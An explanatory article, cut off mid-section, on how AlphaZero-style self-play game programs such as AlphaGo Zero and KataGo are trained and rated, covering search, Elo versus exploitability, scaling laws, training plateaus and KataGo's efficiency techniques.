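# Plateaus and exploitable blind spots in self-play game agents

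## How an AlphaZero-style program trains itself, and how its strength is measured

Self-play is a method of training a game program on games it plays against itself or its own recent versions. Since 2017 it has produced programs that beat the best humans at Go, and the best older programs at chess and shogi (Japanese chess), without studying a single human game. Go was the hardest of these for computers. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that Go programs had hovered around strong amateur level for years when AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo had first learned from records of human games. Its successors dropped the records, and five of them matter here:

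- AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone. It beat the AlphaGo that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, reported in 2017.
- AlphaZero is the more general version, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied to chess, shogi and Go.
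- ELF OpenGo is Facebook's open-source rebuild of AlphaZero for Go, by Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*; it won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.
- Leela Zero is an open-source replication that runs on computing time donated by volunteers, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020).
- KataGo, by Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, is an open-source program that overtook ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation.

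All five use an AlphaZero-style loop. A neural network guides a search, the search plays better than the network alone, and training then moves the network's outputs closer to the search's results. The loop is easier to follow if you know the rules of Go.

### The game of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a 19 × 19 grid, starting with Black. Stones never move. Stones of the same colour that touch along the grid lines, not diagonally, form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones from the board.

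Most of the fighting is over which groups can avoid capture. An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group completely surrounds. If a black group has only one eye, White can fill all the outside liberties and then capture the group by playing in the eye, its last liberty. This fails if the group has two eyes, because a white stone that fills one eye has no liberties, while the black group still has a liberty in the other, so the white stone is removed instead. A group is alive if it has two eyes or can always make them. A group is dead if it can neither make two eyes nor connect to a living group, even while its stones are still on the board.

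Some eyes are false, meaning that the opponent can threaten the stones around them and force the owner to fill them in. Two neighbouring groups of opposite colours may also each lack two eyes, so that each can survive only by capturing the other. The outcome of this capturing race depends mostly on how many liberties each group has. Sometimes the race ends in seki, a standoff in which whoever attacks first loses, so both groups stay on the board.

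Captures can also repeat for ever. In a ko, one player takes a single stone, and the opponent could take the capturing stone straight back. The ko rule forbids this immediate recapture, so the opponent first makes a threat elsewhere and retakes after the player answers it. The broader superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side counts its stones plus the empty points bordered only by its own stones. White also receives komi, typically 7.5 points, to compensate for moving second; the half point prevents ties. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with several handicap stones on the board.

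At the end of a human game, the players usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Computers need a stricter method, and most Go programs train on rules that John Tromp and Bill Taylor set out in *The game of Go*. These rules allow removal by agreement as a shortcut, but self-play programs skip it and count every stone on the board after two passes as alive. If Black has walled off a large corner with one hopeless white stone inside, the empty points there border both colours and count for nobody unless Black captures that stone before passing. Silver and colleagues explained that AlphaGo Zero trained under this scoring because human scoring has no clear result if play stops before the boundaries are settled. KataGo uses a slightly modified form of the rules.

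### One round of the loop

The network takes in the current board, the seven positions before it and the colour to move. Its two main outputs are the policy, which gives a probability for each of 362 moves (361 points and the pass), and the value, a number between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win). The network's weights start out random, so both outputs are uninformative at first. The only reliable information then comes from the rules, which determine who won each finished game.

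To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a look-ahead that grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each addition starts from the current position and walks down the tree. At every position on the way, the walk takes the move *a* with the highest score under a formula known as PUCT:

score(a) = Q(a) + U(a), where U(a) = c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

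Here Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move a, from the point of view of the player choosing. P(a) is the probability the network's policy gives the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves at that position, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore. The bonus U is large for moves that have a high policy probability but few visits, and it shrinks as the search tries the move more often.

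Take a position with three candidate moves after 100 visits, and set c to 1.1, KataGo's figure. The other numbers are invented.

| Move | Policy P | Visits N(a) | Average value Q | Bonus U | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.193 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.127 | 0.177 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.183 | 0.203 |

Move A has the highest average value, but the search visits C next because it has hardly explored it. If the network gives the new position a value of −0.40 for the player choosing the move, C's average falls to −0.05, its score drops to about 0.11, and the search goes back to A. If the value is +0.50, C's average rises to 0.10 and its score to about 0.26, and the search visits C again. A move that the policy underrates can gain visits this way, provided it gets its first few and the value output is high for the good positions it leads to.

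When a walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program adds it, evaluates it once with the network, and averages the value into every move along the path. In training, AlphaGo Zero did this 1,600 times per move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and AlphaZero did it 800 times. Researchers measure search effort by counting these repetitions, which they call "visits" ("playouts" means nearly the same).

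The program then chooses a move based on the visit counts. For the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaGo Zero picked moves at random in proportion to their visits, to vary the games, and after that it played the most visited move. It also mixed random noise into the policy at the root of the search tree, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search would sometimes try moves to which the policy gave almost no probability.

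Every position of the game goes into storage with two labels. One is the share of visits each move received, written π; had the search in the table stopped at 100 visits, π would be 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The other is the final result z, +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

in which v and p are the network's value and policy for that position. The first term penalises a wrong guess about the winner. The second is smallest when the policy equals the visit shares. The third, with a small weight λ, discourages extreme weights and so guards against memorising the data. In the example the second term is 0.774 for the old policy of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and it could fall no lower than 0.746, which the network would reach by outputting exactly 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If the network's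 value for the position was 0.10 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.81.

The value label is crude because every position in a game gets the same result. A good move in a lost game therefore counts as a step towards defeat, and only averaging over many games corrects this. The result also comes from a game between copies of one program, so the value output learns to predict who wins when both sides play as that program does, which can differ from who would win under perfect play.

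AlphaGo Zero drew its training positions from the latest 500,000 self-play games and tested a new version of the network every 1,000 training steps. The new version generated the next self-play games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best version. AlphaZero dropped this test and always generated games with the latest weights. The first AlphaGo Zero run produced 4.9 million games in three days, and a larger run produced 29 million in 40 days.

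### Why a round should improve play

The loop works only if the visit shares are a better policy than the network's own. Search made the finished AlphaGo Zero much stronger. Silver and colleagues entered the network in a tournament without search, playing its most probable move each turn, and it earned a rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. With search, the same network reached 5,185. Search is thus a policy-improvement step, which turns the network's policy into a stronger one. Training then moves the network toward that stronger policy, and the next search starts from the updated network.

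Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed much the same loop and called it expert iteration. The search is the slow "expert", and the network is the fast "apprentice" trained to imitate it. They tested the two halves of the loop separately on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. A network trained to copy a plain tree search was about as strong as that search, winning 87 of 162 games against it without looking ahead. When a trained network guided the search, the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one. Doubling the amount of plain search gave a win rate of only 56%.

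A network trained on the full spread of visits was also about 50 rating points stronger than one trained only on the chosen move, although the two predicted the search's moves about equally well. The spread shows when two moves are nearly equally good, so the network can be most accurate in positions where the choice matters. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) supports this approach by showing that the visit shares approximate the solution to an optimisation problem, which is roughly to find the policy that does best on the search's value estimates without straying too far from the network's original policy.

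According to Anthony and colleagues, the gap between expert and apprentice limits how much the apprentice can improve in a round, since an apprentice that only imitates will not normally outplay the expert. The apprentice may improve less than this if it imitates the expert poorly. A loop can therefore slow down because search adds little to what the network already does, or because the network cannot learn what search adds.

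A round of training may not help in every kind of position, because the search relies on the same value output that it is supposed to correct. Silver and colleagues argued that averaging over many positions lets the network's errors cancel out, whereas the traditional chess method, which backs up the single best line, carries the largest error to the root of the search tree. That argument is persuasive when the errors are scattered, but if the network misjudges a whole type of position in the same direction, the average will be wrong too, and more search helps only if it reaches beyond those positions. Programs can also learn skills in an unexpected order. AlphaGo Zero mastered the ladder, a zigzag capturing sequence that human beginners learn in their first lessons, only late in training.

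### What the loop needs from a game

The search needs an exact way to determine which moves are legal and what position each one leads to. AlphaGo Zero used the rules of Go for this, and also to score any line of search that reached the end of a game. The game also needs a clear result, because that result, z, is the only training label that doesn't come from the program's own estimates. To make sure games finished, AlphaGo Zero stopped any that reached 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board, and scored the position as it stood.

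Self-play also requires a game that is quick to simulate. At 1,600 visits a move, a game of 200 moves takes about 320,000 steps of search, and the loop needs millions of games. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the final published version of the AlphaZero paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that DeepMind used 5,000 of its specialised chips to play the games and only 16 newer ones to train the network on them. The Go run lasted 13 days. Anthony and colleagues likewise used most of their running time to produce expert moves, and they chose Hex partly because its simple rules make it quick to simulate. Board games meet all these requirements, but a task with vague success criteria, or one where each attempt takes a week, does not.

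### Rating and exploitability

The usual measure of strength is the Elo scale, which turns results between players into one number for each of them. If players A and B have ratings a and b, then

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives odds of 10 to 1. (The DeepMind papers print the formula with the constant *e* in place of 10, but the 75% they quote for a 200-point gap fits only the version with 10.)

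In AlphaGo Zero's final tournament, for example, the program had a rating of 5,185, and AlphaGo Master, an earlier program that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, had a rating of 4,858. For this 327-point difference, the formula predicts that AlphaGo Zero would win 1 / (1 + 10^(−327/400)), or about 87%, of games between them. In a separate match at a slower pace, it won 89 of 100. The formula can also convert win rates into rating differences. AlphaZero's 61% win rate against AlphaGo Zero corresponds to a lead of 78 points, and the 55% that a new AlphaGo Zero network needed to replace the current one corresponds to a lead of 35.

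Large rating gaps are less reliable than small ones. The 2,130 points between AlphaGo Zero with and without search imply odds of about 200,000 to 1, but nobody played enough games between the two to measure this. The odds are inferred from results against players rated in between. Ratings also depend on the choice of opponents. Silver and colleagues included matches against humans because ratings based only on games among versions of AlphaGo were unrealistically high. More fundamentally, giving each player a single rating assumes that strength is transitive, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. Rock-paper-scissors violates that assumption, and Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) warn in *Approximate Exploitability* that ratings are misleading in any game that behaves like it.

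Their alternative, exploitability, comes from game theory. Fix a player π and let the opponent be anyone at all. Write V for the result that perfect play guarantees from π's side of the board, and u(π, σ) for π's average result against an opponent σ. Then

shortfall of π = V − (the lowest u(π, σ) over all opponents σ)

and exploitability is the average of this shortfall over the two sides, Black and White. The opponent that produces the lowest result is the best response to π. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, perfect play guarantees 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to paper and has an exploitability of 1, while one who mixes the three evenly has 0.

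Elo compares a player with the opponents it has played, while exploitability depends on the worst possible opponent. A program can therefore gain hundreds of Elo points by beating its predecessors and still lose to a line of play that none of them tried. Training does not necessarily reduce exploitability. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent for 100,000 episodes of Leduc poker, a miniature form of the game, using a standard learning method without search. The agent ended up slightly more exploitable than a player choosing at random, at 4.78 against 4.74 summed over both sides.

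Nobody can compute exact exploitability in a game as large as Go, which has around 10^170 possible positions, and the figure would not be very informative. Komi rules out ties, so one side can always win with perfect play. A program that always answers a position in the same way either wins every game from that side or loses to some fixed sequence of moves. If it loses to one, it is by the strict definition as exploitable as a program that resigns on move one. Timbers and colleagues make the same point about a strong chess program with a single hole in its play. They instead freeze the program, train a new opponent to beat it, and measure how much training that takes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) took the same view when they attacked KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They assumed from the outset that it had weak spots, and tracked the attacker's win rate and the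 computation needed to reach it.

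## When the rating curve flattens, and why

On a calendar, the rating of a self-play program usually climbs steeply for the first few days and then bends into a line that looks almost flat. A flat stretch can have any of four causes:

- Each doubling of computation still adds the same number of Elo points, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.
- The network is too small to absorb what the search finds.
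- A training setting, such as how far each step moves the weights, is holding the network back.
- The program is close to perfect play and has little left to gain.

Researchers cannot tell from the curve alone which cause made it flatten. In small games, they can find out by training many programs of different sizes and comparing the best of them with a solver, a program that plays perfectly. Full-board Go has no solver, so the evidence there is less direct.

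### Constant gains per doubling

Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Hex boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The best rating rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in training computation, or about 150 per doubling, and levelled off only at perfect play. Larger boards needed more computation for the same performance, but the increase was regular, so experiments on small boards could forecast results on larger ones.

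Suppose a program on fixed hardware gains 150 Elo each time its training time doubles. It gains 150 between day 1 and day 2, another 150 by day 4, and another 150 by day 8. Between days 64 and 128, it gains the same 150, which is little more than 2 Elo a day. Nothing has gone wrong with the training, and on a logarithmic time axis the curve would be a straight line.

Jones also measured how far search can substitute for training. A program with ten times the training computation needs only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. If one program needs 1,500 visits a move to reach a certain rating, a program with ten times the training would need about 100. The extra training is done once, but it reduces the search needed for every move.

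Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran a similar study on two other games. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into an upright board and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five and end every turn by rotating one quarter of the board. The networks were simple and fully connected, with layers between 4 and 256 units wide. Each program trained for up to 10,000 steps with 300 visits a move, and the researchers repeated every run six times from different random starts. They then rated 1,326 Connect Four programs and 714 Pentago programs by having programs for the same game play each other.

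Again the best ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of computation. Neumann and Gros point out that this is a familiar law in disguise. Elo rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a positive number γ, its strength, and sets

expected score of A against B = γ(A) / (γ(A) + γ(B))

with a draw counting as half a win. One can picture γ as a number of lottery tickets, with one draw deciding each game. The Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀ γ. So if the rating grows as c × log₁₀ C, where C is computation, then γ grows as C raised to the power α = c/400. A straight line in Elo is a power law in strength, the same kind of law that describes how the errors of language models shrink as the models grow.

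| Game | Exponent α for computation | Elo per doubling | Expected score with twice the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 1.3 | about 150 | about 70% |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 66 | 59% |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 66 | 59% |

Neumann and Gros calculated the Hex exponent from Jones's results. Jones's rule of thumb, that a program with twice the computation wins about two-thirds of the games, corresponds to an exponent of 1. Neumann and Gros could not explain why extra computation helps so much more in Hex than in their two games. The cause may be the game itself or the networks, since Jones's grew both deeper and wider while theirs grew only wider. They also left most training settings at default values and expect that tuning could change the exponents, so the straight line is better established than any particular slope.

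### Whether returns diminish depends on the measure

A straight line in Elo can support opposite claims about progress. Take a program with an exponent of 0.55 and an opponent that never changes and starts out equal to it:

| Computation | Strength γ | Elo lead | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.46 | 66 | 59% |
| 4 | 2.14 | 132 | 68% |
| 32 | 6.73 | 331 | 87% |
| 1,024 | 45.3 | 662 | 98% |

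The first doubling raises the expected score by nine percentage points, while the doubling from 512 to 1,024 raises it by one. Both doublings add the same amount of Elo, but the first adds 0.46 to strength and the last adds about 14. Progress therefore appears to slow when measured by wins and to speed up when measured by strength. The last doubling also uses 512 times as much extra computation as the first. Per unit of computation, strength has diminishing returns when the exponent is below 1, as in Connect Four, and increasing returns when it is above 1, as in Hex.

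*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) analyzes competition between two developers whose computation grows exponentially, one faster than the other. On any measure that has an upper limit and never falls as computation rises, the gap between them eventually shrinks toward zero because both approach the limit. On a measure without a limit, the gap generally persists unless the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation. Elo grows faster than that, with the logarithm of computation. If one developer doubles its computation every year and the other quadruples it, an exponent of 0.55 widens the Elo gap by 66 points a year, even as both programs' win rates against any fixed opponent approach 100%.

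In their example, chess engines may keep improving over many more orders of magnitude of computation, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so the extra strength is useless for that purpose. Fogelson and colleagues say only that strength in a game *may* be unlimited, depending on the game and on whether it allows draws. In practice, it has a limit wherever programs come near perfect play, as they did in all three games in the first table.

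### Networks that are too small, and too large

In Connect Four and Pentago, strength also followed a power law in network size. With enough training, γ grew as the number of weights to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, or a little over 100 Elo for each doubling in size. Each network therefore reached a plateau that only a larger network could get past.

Together, the two laws give the best network size for a given amount of computation, C. The strength of the best program grows as C^0.55, and the strength of a fully trained network with N weights grows as N^0.88. For both to hold, N must grow as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62, so ten times the computation calls for a network about four times as large. The best networks in the experiments followed this rule closely. Each reached its most efficient point long before its curve flattened. It would have kept improving for a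 good while with more training, but a larger network would have made better use of the same computation.

Neumann and Gros suggest that this may explain why AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero improved very little late in training. Both had networks far smaller than the optimum under the Connect Four and Pentago rule. If the rule carried over to Go, networks up to a hundred times larger would have produced stronger programs with the same training compute. But the rule may well not carry over, because Go is a far larger game and DeepMind used a different kind of network. Small networks also have an advantage in play, because they allow more visits in the same time. With equal computation per move, larger fully trained Connect Four networks did better only up to a point.

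Larger networks can do worse even with no time limit. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained programs on checkers and on Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds. In both games, ratings rose steadily with network size and then abruptly began to fall. Oware programs trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play does not explain the drop.

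One explanation is based on how often each position appears in self-play. The frequency of the nth most common position is roughly proportional to 1/n, a pattern called Zipf's law. Networks learn to evaluate the common positions accurately first. In Connect Four, these are openings, which are much harder to evaluate by calculation than late positions because more of the game remains. The networks still evaluated them more accurately than rare, late positions that a solver finishes quickly. A network's accuracy on a position therefore depends more on how often the position appears in self-play than on how hard it is to evaluate.

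In Oware and checkers, pieces leave the board until one side has none, so games often end in the same few nearly empty positions. These endings are common enough that learning them competes with learning the openings. Large Oware networks evaluated endings better than small ones did, but openings worse. The gain is worth less than the loss, because even a weak search can solve an ending with few possible moves. The largest Oware network first learned the openings, then lost part of that knowledge late in training while its evaluation of endings kept improving. Neumann and Gros suspect that the training labels are the cause. An ending's result is practically settled, so its label stays fixed, whereas an opening's label shifts as the program changes its play.

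The forgetting is well documented, but its link to the fall in ratings is less certain. Removing late positions from the training data did not fix the problem in Oware, and the pattern was harder to see in checkers. Go should be less vulnerable to this failure because its games end on crowded boards that rarely repeat. KataGo did better with larger networks.

### How researchers recognise perfect play

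A solver can show that a plateau is a real ceiling. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros played each program against a solver, and the straight-line trend in ratings broke when the networks came within 10 Elo of the solver. For Pentago, they built a near-perfect opponent by giving their best program ten times the usual search and a four-terabyte database of solved positions, which guaranteed that its early moves were optimal. Ratings flattened there too as the programs approached this opponent's level.

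The Connect Four solver also let the researchers check the ratings themselves, in a way that isn't possible for Go. Programs trained by the same method may share habits, and their ratings could then reflect those habits more than general skill. To test this, the researchers added varying amounts of randomness to the solver to create opponents at every level from random to perfect. The trained programs' ratings against these opponents rose with network size at almost the same rate as before.

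### KataGo's 2020 run

The best public record of a long Go training run is KataGo's table of ratings for the version trained between December 2019 and June 2020. The ratings come from tens of thousands of test games at 1,200 visits per move. Network size is measured in blocks, each a small stack of layers.

| Day of training | Network | Elo | Gain per day since previous row | Gain per doubling of days |
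|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 20 blocks | 959 | | |
| 38.5 | 20 blocks | 1,293 | 14.5 | 254 |
| 117 | 40 blocks | 1,687 | 5.0 | 246 |
| 145.5 | 40 blocks | 1,690 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 157 | 40 blocks | 1,919 | 19.9 | about 2,100 |

Up to day 117, the program gained about 250 Elo with each doubling of training time. Because this growth was logarithmic, the daily gain fell by two-thirds, which made the run seem to be slowing down. The program then stalled, gaining 3 Elo between day 117 and day 145.5 instead of the roughly 80 expected at the earlier rate.

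A change in the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights, ended the stall. A high rate helps a network learn quickly and keep up with new data, but the weights keep jumping around a good solution without settling into it. KataGo's developers cut the rate by a factor of 3.5, and by day 150 the rating had reached 1,788. They then halved the rate, and on day 157 the network stood at 1,919, about 125 Elo above the earlier trend. The network had gained 229 Elo in 12 days, which would have been impossible if it had already reached the ceiling of perfect play, so the training settings had caused the stall. The cuts also released gains that the high rate had hidden, so there is no reason to expect that pace to continue.

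The middle of the run is less regular than the table suggests, partly because the hardware grew from 28 graphics processors in the first two weeks to 36 and then, from day 38, to 46. Counting processor-days instead of days lowers the gain per doubling from about 250 to about 210.

The switch from 20 to 40 blocks makes a bigger difference. Every network got the same number of visits in the test games, so a 40-block network used roughly twice as much computation per move as a 20-block network of the same width. The developers also kept training a 20-block network, which reached 1,529 Elo on day 117. With network size held constant, the gain from day 38.5 to day 117 was therefore 236 Elo, or about 147 per doubling of days, well below the 254 of the preceding stretch. The 20-block network trailed the 40-block network by 60 Elo around day 47 and by 158 on day 117. Part of the steady gain of 250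 Elo per doubling therefore came from moving to a larger network before the old one plateaued.

Experiments with outside data may also have contributed to the stall. KataGo learned only from its own games for the first 117 days, but in the last 40 the developers tried adding outside data and reported mixed results. These experiments do not explain the recovery, because some of them continued through it and the developers attribute the large gains to the learning-rate cuts. The 30-block network in the same run also stayed flat, at 1,643 on day 117 and 1,648 on day 145.5, and then rose to 1,908.

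KataGo's developers warn that these ratings come mostly from games between networks of the same training run, so they may not exactly predict results against other programs, or even between KataGo networks far apart in strength.

### Go and chess programs in 2026

KataGo is still improving. In November 2020, a public run on volunteers' computers began where the 2020 run had ended. By late 2026 it had produced over 106 million training games, and KataGo's training site showed about 408,000 new games in a week. At that pace, doubling the total would take five years. Even if doubling the number of games still added 250 Elo, which is probably an overestimate, KataGo would gain only about 50 Elo a year.

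Changes to the network and its training can add strength much faster. The run moved to a new type of network in August 2026, and in September the developers reported that training problems were probably keeping it weaker than it should be and that they expected "free further improvements" from fixing them. They had similarly cautioned in March 2023 that a new network might be underrated because they had kept its learning rate high. A mid-run rating depends on the current settings as well as on what the program has learned.

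The site also warns that its ratings "might still be mildly inflated" because KataGo's networks play only each other, as happened with AlphaGo's versions. The developers vary the opponents to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but all of them are KataGo networks. There is some outside evidence that the strength is real, since KataGo wins more than 80% or 90% of its games against various older benchmark programs even when they have far more computation.

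In chess, the open-source engine Stockfish gained up to 46 Elo with version 18 and up to 44 with version 19. Its developers propose changes and keep the ones that do well in test games, rather than running an AlphaZero-style loop. The gains are therefore better evidence about how much chess engines can still improve than about self-play.

Draws make it hard to measure how much room for improvement remains. A lead of 46 Elo means an expected score of 56.6%, which an engine that never loses can reach by winning 13% of its games and drawing the rest. If 95% of the games were drawn, an engine that won all the others would score only 52.5%, a lead of 17 Elo. Two very strong engines can therefore look nearly equal either because one is barely better or because the better one has few chances to win. Most experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, in which case the measured gains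 should shrink as engines approach it. Starting games from unbalanced openings produces more wins and larger rating differences, so a gain in Elo also depends on which openings the testers choose.

### Two stones against the world's best player

Win rates against humans have a similar problem. Once a program wins practically every even game, further improvement no longer shows in its win rate. A handicap makes the games closer, so the results can vary again. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one with a handicap.

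The handicap was two stones. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. Shin lost the first game badly. In the second, he chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less space to catch up. He won by 4.5 points after 299 moves, and said afterwards that at one stage he had thought he was losing.

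According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, a Hong Kong report on the deciding game, the two stones gave Shin an opening lead of 18.5 points and an estimated 99% chance of winning. He won by 11.5 points. Such an estimate normally comes from a Go program and applies to a game in which both sides play like that program. Shin lost the first game with about the same head start.

The scores give a rough idea of the margin. Shin lost all of his lead in the first game, and gave up about 14 points of it in the second and about 7 in the third. A player who is ahead will often trade points for safety, so the scores of the two wins may overstate the difference in skill. Still, they fit the view in Efimenko's course on the match, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), that humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms and that the stones and extra time were meant to make the match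 roughly equal.

Three games are too few to measure the margin precisely, since a player with a 25% chance of winning each game would still win such a match about one time in six. KataGo would also have been stronger with more time per move. The result is consistent with a margin of about two stones under these conditions, perhaps somewhat more or less. It does not show that humans have caught up since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in an even match, or how far KataGo is from perfect play.

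Players much weaker than Shin had already beaten KataGo without a handicap by luring it into the ring of stones, a weakness that its ratings did not reveal. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but that is true only of conventional play.

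## How KataGo reached the same strength with a fiftieth of the computation

KataGo became superhuman with relatively little computation. Its main run, in May and June 2019, used about 27 graphics processors (GPUs) for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo had used 2,000 GPUs of the same model for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years, and ended up slightly weaker. It used about 53 times as much computation as KataGo, a ratio Wu rounds to 50.

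### How sound the comparison is

GPU time depends partly on how well engineers use the hardware. Wu therefore made a second estimate, which counts how often each program consulted its network during self-play and weights each evaluation by the network's size:

cost of one evaluation ∝ b × c²

Here b is the number of blocks and c the number of channels, the features that a layer computes at every point of the board. KataGo began with 6 blocks and 96 channels. It moved to larger networks after 0.75, 1.75 and 7.5 days and finished with 20 blocks and 256 channels, the same size as ELF's network. By the formula, an evaluation by the first network took a twenty-fourth of the computation of one by the last. Wu estimated ELF's total evaluations from the average game length and 1,600 evaluations per move, then subtracted 20% for positions the search had already seen. By this measure, KataGo again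 used about a fiftieth of ELF's computation.

KataGo needed less computation than ELF in large part because it played fewer games and searched less per move. It played 4.2 million games, while ELF's model took 20 million, according to Facebook's *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights* (2019). KataGo also averaged no more than 400 playouts per move, against ELF's 1,600. Together these differences make a factor of about 19, and KataGo's small early networks explain part of the rest. It is harder to explain how KataGo learned as much from about a fifth as many games.

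Matches against ELF provide good evidence that KataGo reached the same strength. Wu ran three matches of 400 games each on a single GPU. KataGo won 239 games when both programs used 1,600 playouts per move, 246 when both had 9 seconds per move, and 254 when both had 7.5 seconds. The narrowest result implies a lead of 69 Elo, give or take 36.

Wu also estimates that KataGo learned about ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero, but this figure is rougher. Leela Zero's final network had 40 blocks, which raised its rating in games at equal visits. It also learned partly from ELF's games, and Wu did not count the computation used to generate them. Both facts make Leela Zero look more efficient, while the bugs that slowed the first 10% to 15% of its run make it look less so.

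AlphaZero is even harder to compare. Wu puts its main Go run at 41 years of computation on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. That is 29 times KataGo's 1.4 GPU-years, but a TPU and a GPU do different amounts of work in a year, and DeepMind never released AlphaZero for others to play against. The 41 TPU-years figure is also uncertain. It corresponds to 5,000 chips running for three days, but the final AlphaZero paper gives 13 days for the Go run, which would make about 178 TPU-years.

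### More games without shallower lessons

An AlphaZero-style program learns from value labels and policy labels, and with limited computation, improving one kind comes at the expense of the other. Each game yields only one result to use as a value label, so value training benefits from playing many games with little search, even if the play is slightly worse. The first AlphaGo trained a decent value network on games played with no search. Every move yields a policy label, but the label is useful only if the search was deep enough to depart from the network's existing policy. Informal tests in the Leela Zero project suggested that a search close to AlphaZero's 800 visits was best for training the policy.

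KataGo does both by randomly varying the number of playouts from move to move, which Wu calls playout cap randomization. On a quarter of the moves, it runs a full search of 600 playouts, later raised to 1,000. On the rest, it runs a fast search of 100 playouts, later raised to 200, with the exploration noise turned off so that it plays as well as it can. Only the positions with a full search go into the training data.

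Suppose a game lasts 240 moves and there is enough computation for 240,000 playouts. A program that always uses 1,000 playouts per move can play one game, which produces one result and 240 deep policy labels. KataGo's later settings use 1,000 playouts on a quarter of moves and 200 on the rest, an average of 400, so the same computation is enough for two and a half games. These produce two and a half results and 150 deep policy labels, which is 150% more results for training the value output but 38% fewer deep labels for training the policy.

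Wu found that the program learned faster with the random mix than with fixed searches of 100, 150, 200, 250 or 600 playouts. With 600 playouts, it played so few games that its network began to memorise them, so Wu had to double the number of past positions the network trained on.

### Exploring bad moves without learning them

The search described earlier can rescue a move that the policy underrates, but only if the move's first visits go well. Wu noticed that good moves often failed this test. Random noise would get such a move a first look, the network would misjudge the resulting position, and the search would not return to it. KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of playouts to every move at the root that has received at least one:

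minimum(a) = √(k × P(a) × N), with k = 2

P(a) is the policy probability after the noise, and N is the total number of playouts so far. A move with a probability of 0.01 gets at least 4 playouts out of 800 and 8 out of 3,200. Because of the square root, the guaranteed share shrinks as the search grows.

Most moves searched because of noise are bad, however. AlphaZero trains its policy to match each move's share of visits, so forcing more visits would teach the network to play more bad moves. KataGo corrects for this after the search, in a step called policy target pruning. It subtracts playouts from every move except the one with the most, removing at most the guaranteed minimum from each. Removing playouts raises a move's exploration bonus, so the subtraction stops before the move's PUCT score reaches that of the leading move. If only one playout is left, KataGo removes that too.

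Move C in the earlier example had a policy probability of 0.10 and received 5 of the 100 visits, so its minimum was about 4.5 visits. If those visits had given it an average value of −0.40, KataGo could remove four of them, because C's score would rise only to about 0.15, still below the 0.193 of the leading move A. KataGo would then remove the last visit too, leaving C with zero in the label. With its actual average of 0.02, C scores 0.203, which is above A's score, so the search would have made those visits without the minimum and C keeps all five.

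Pruning separates how widely the program searches from what it trains the network on. In AlphaZero, one distribution serves both purposes, and Wu sees no reason why the best spread for search should also be the best for training.

### Information from the whole board

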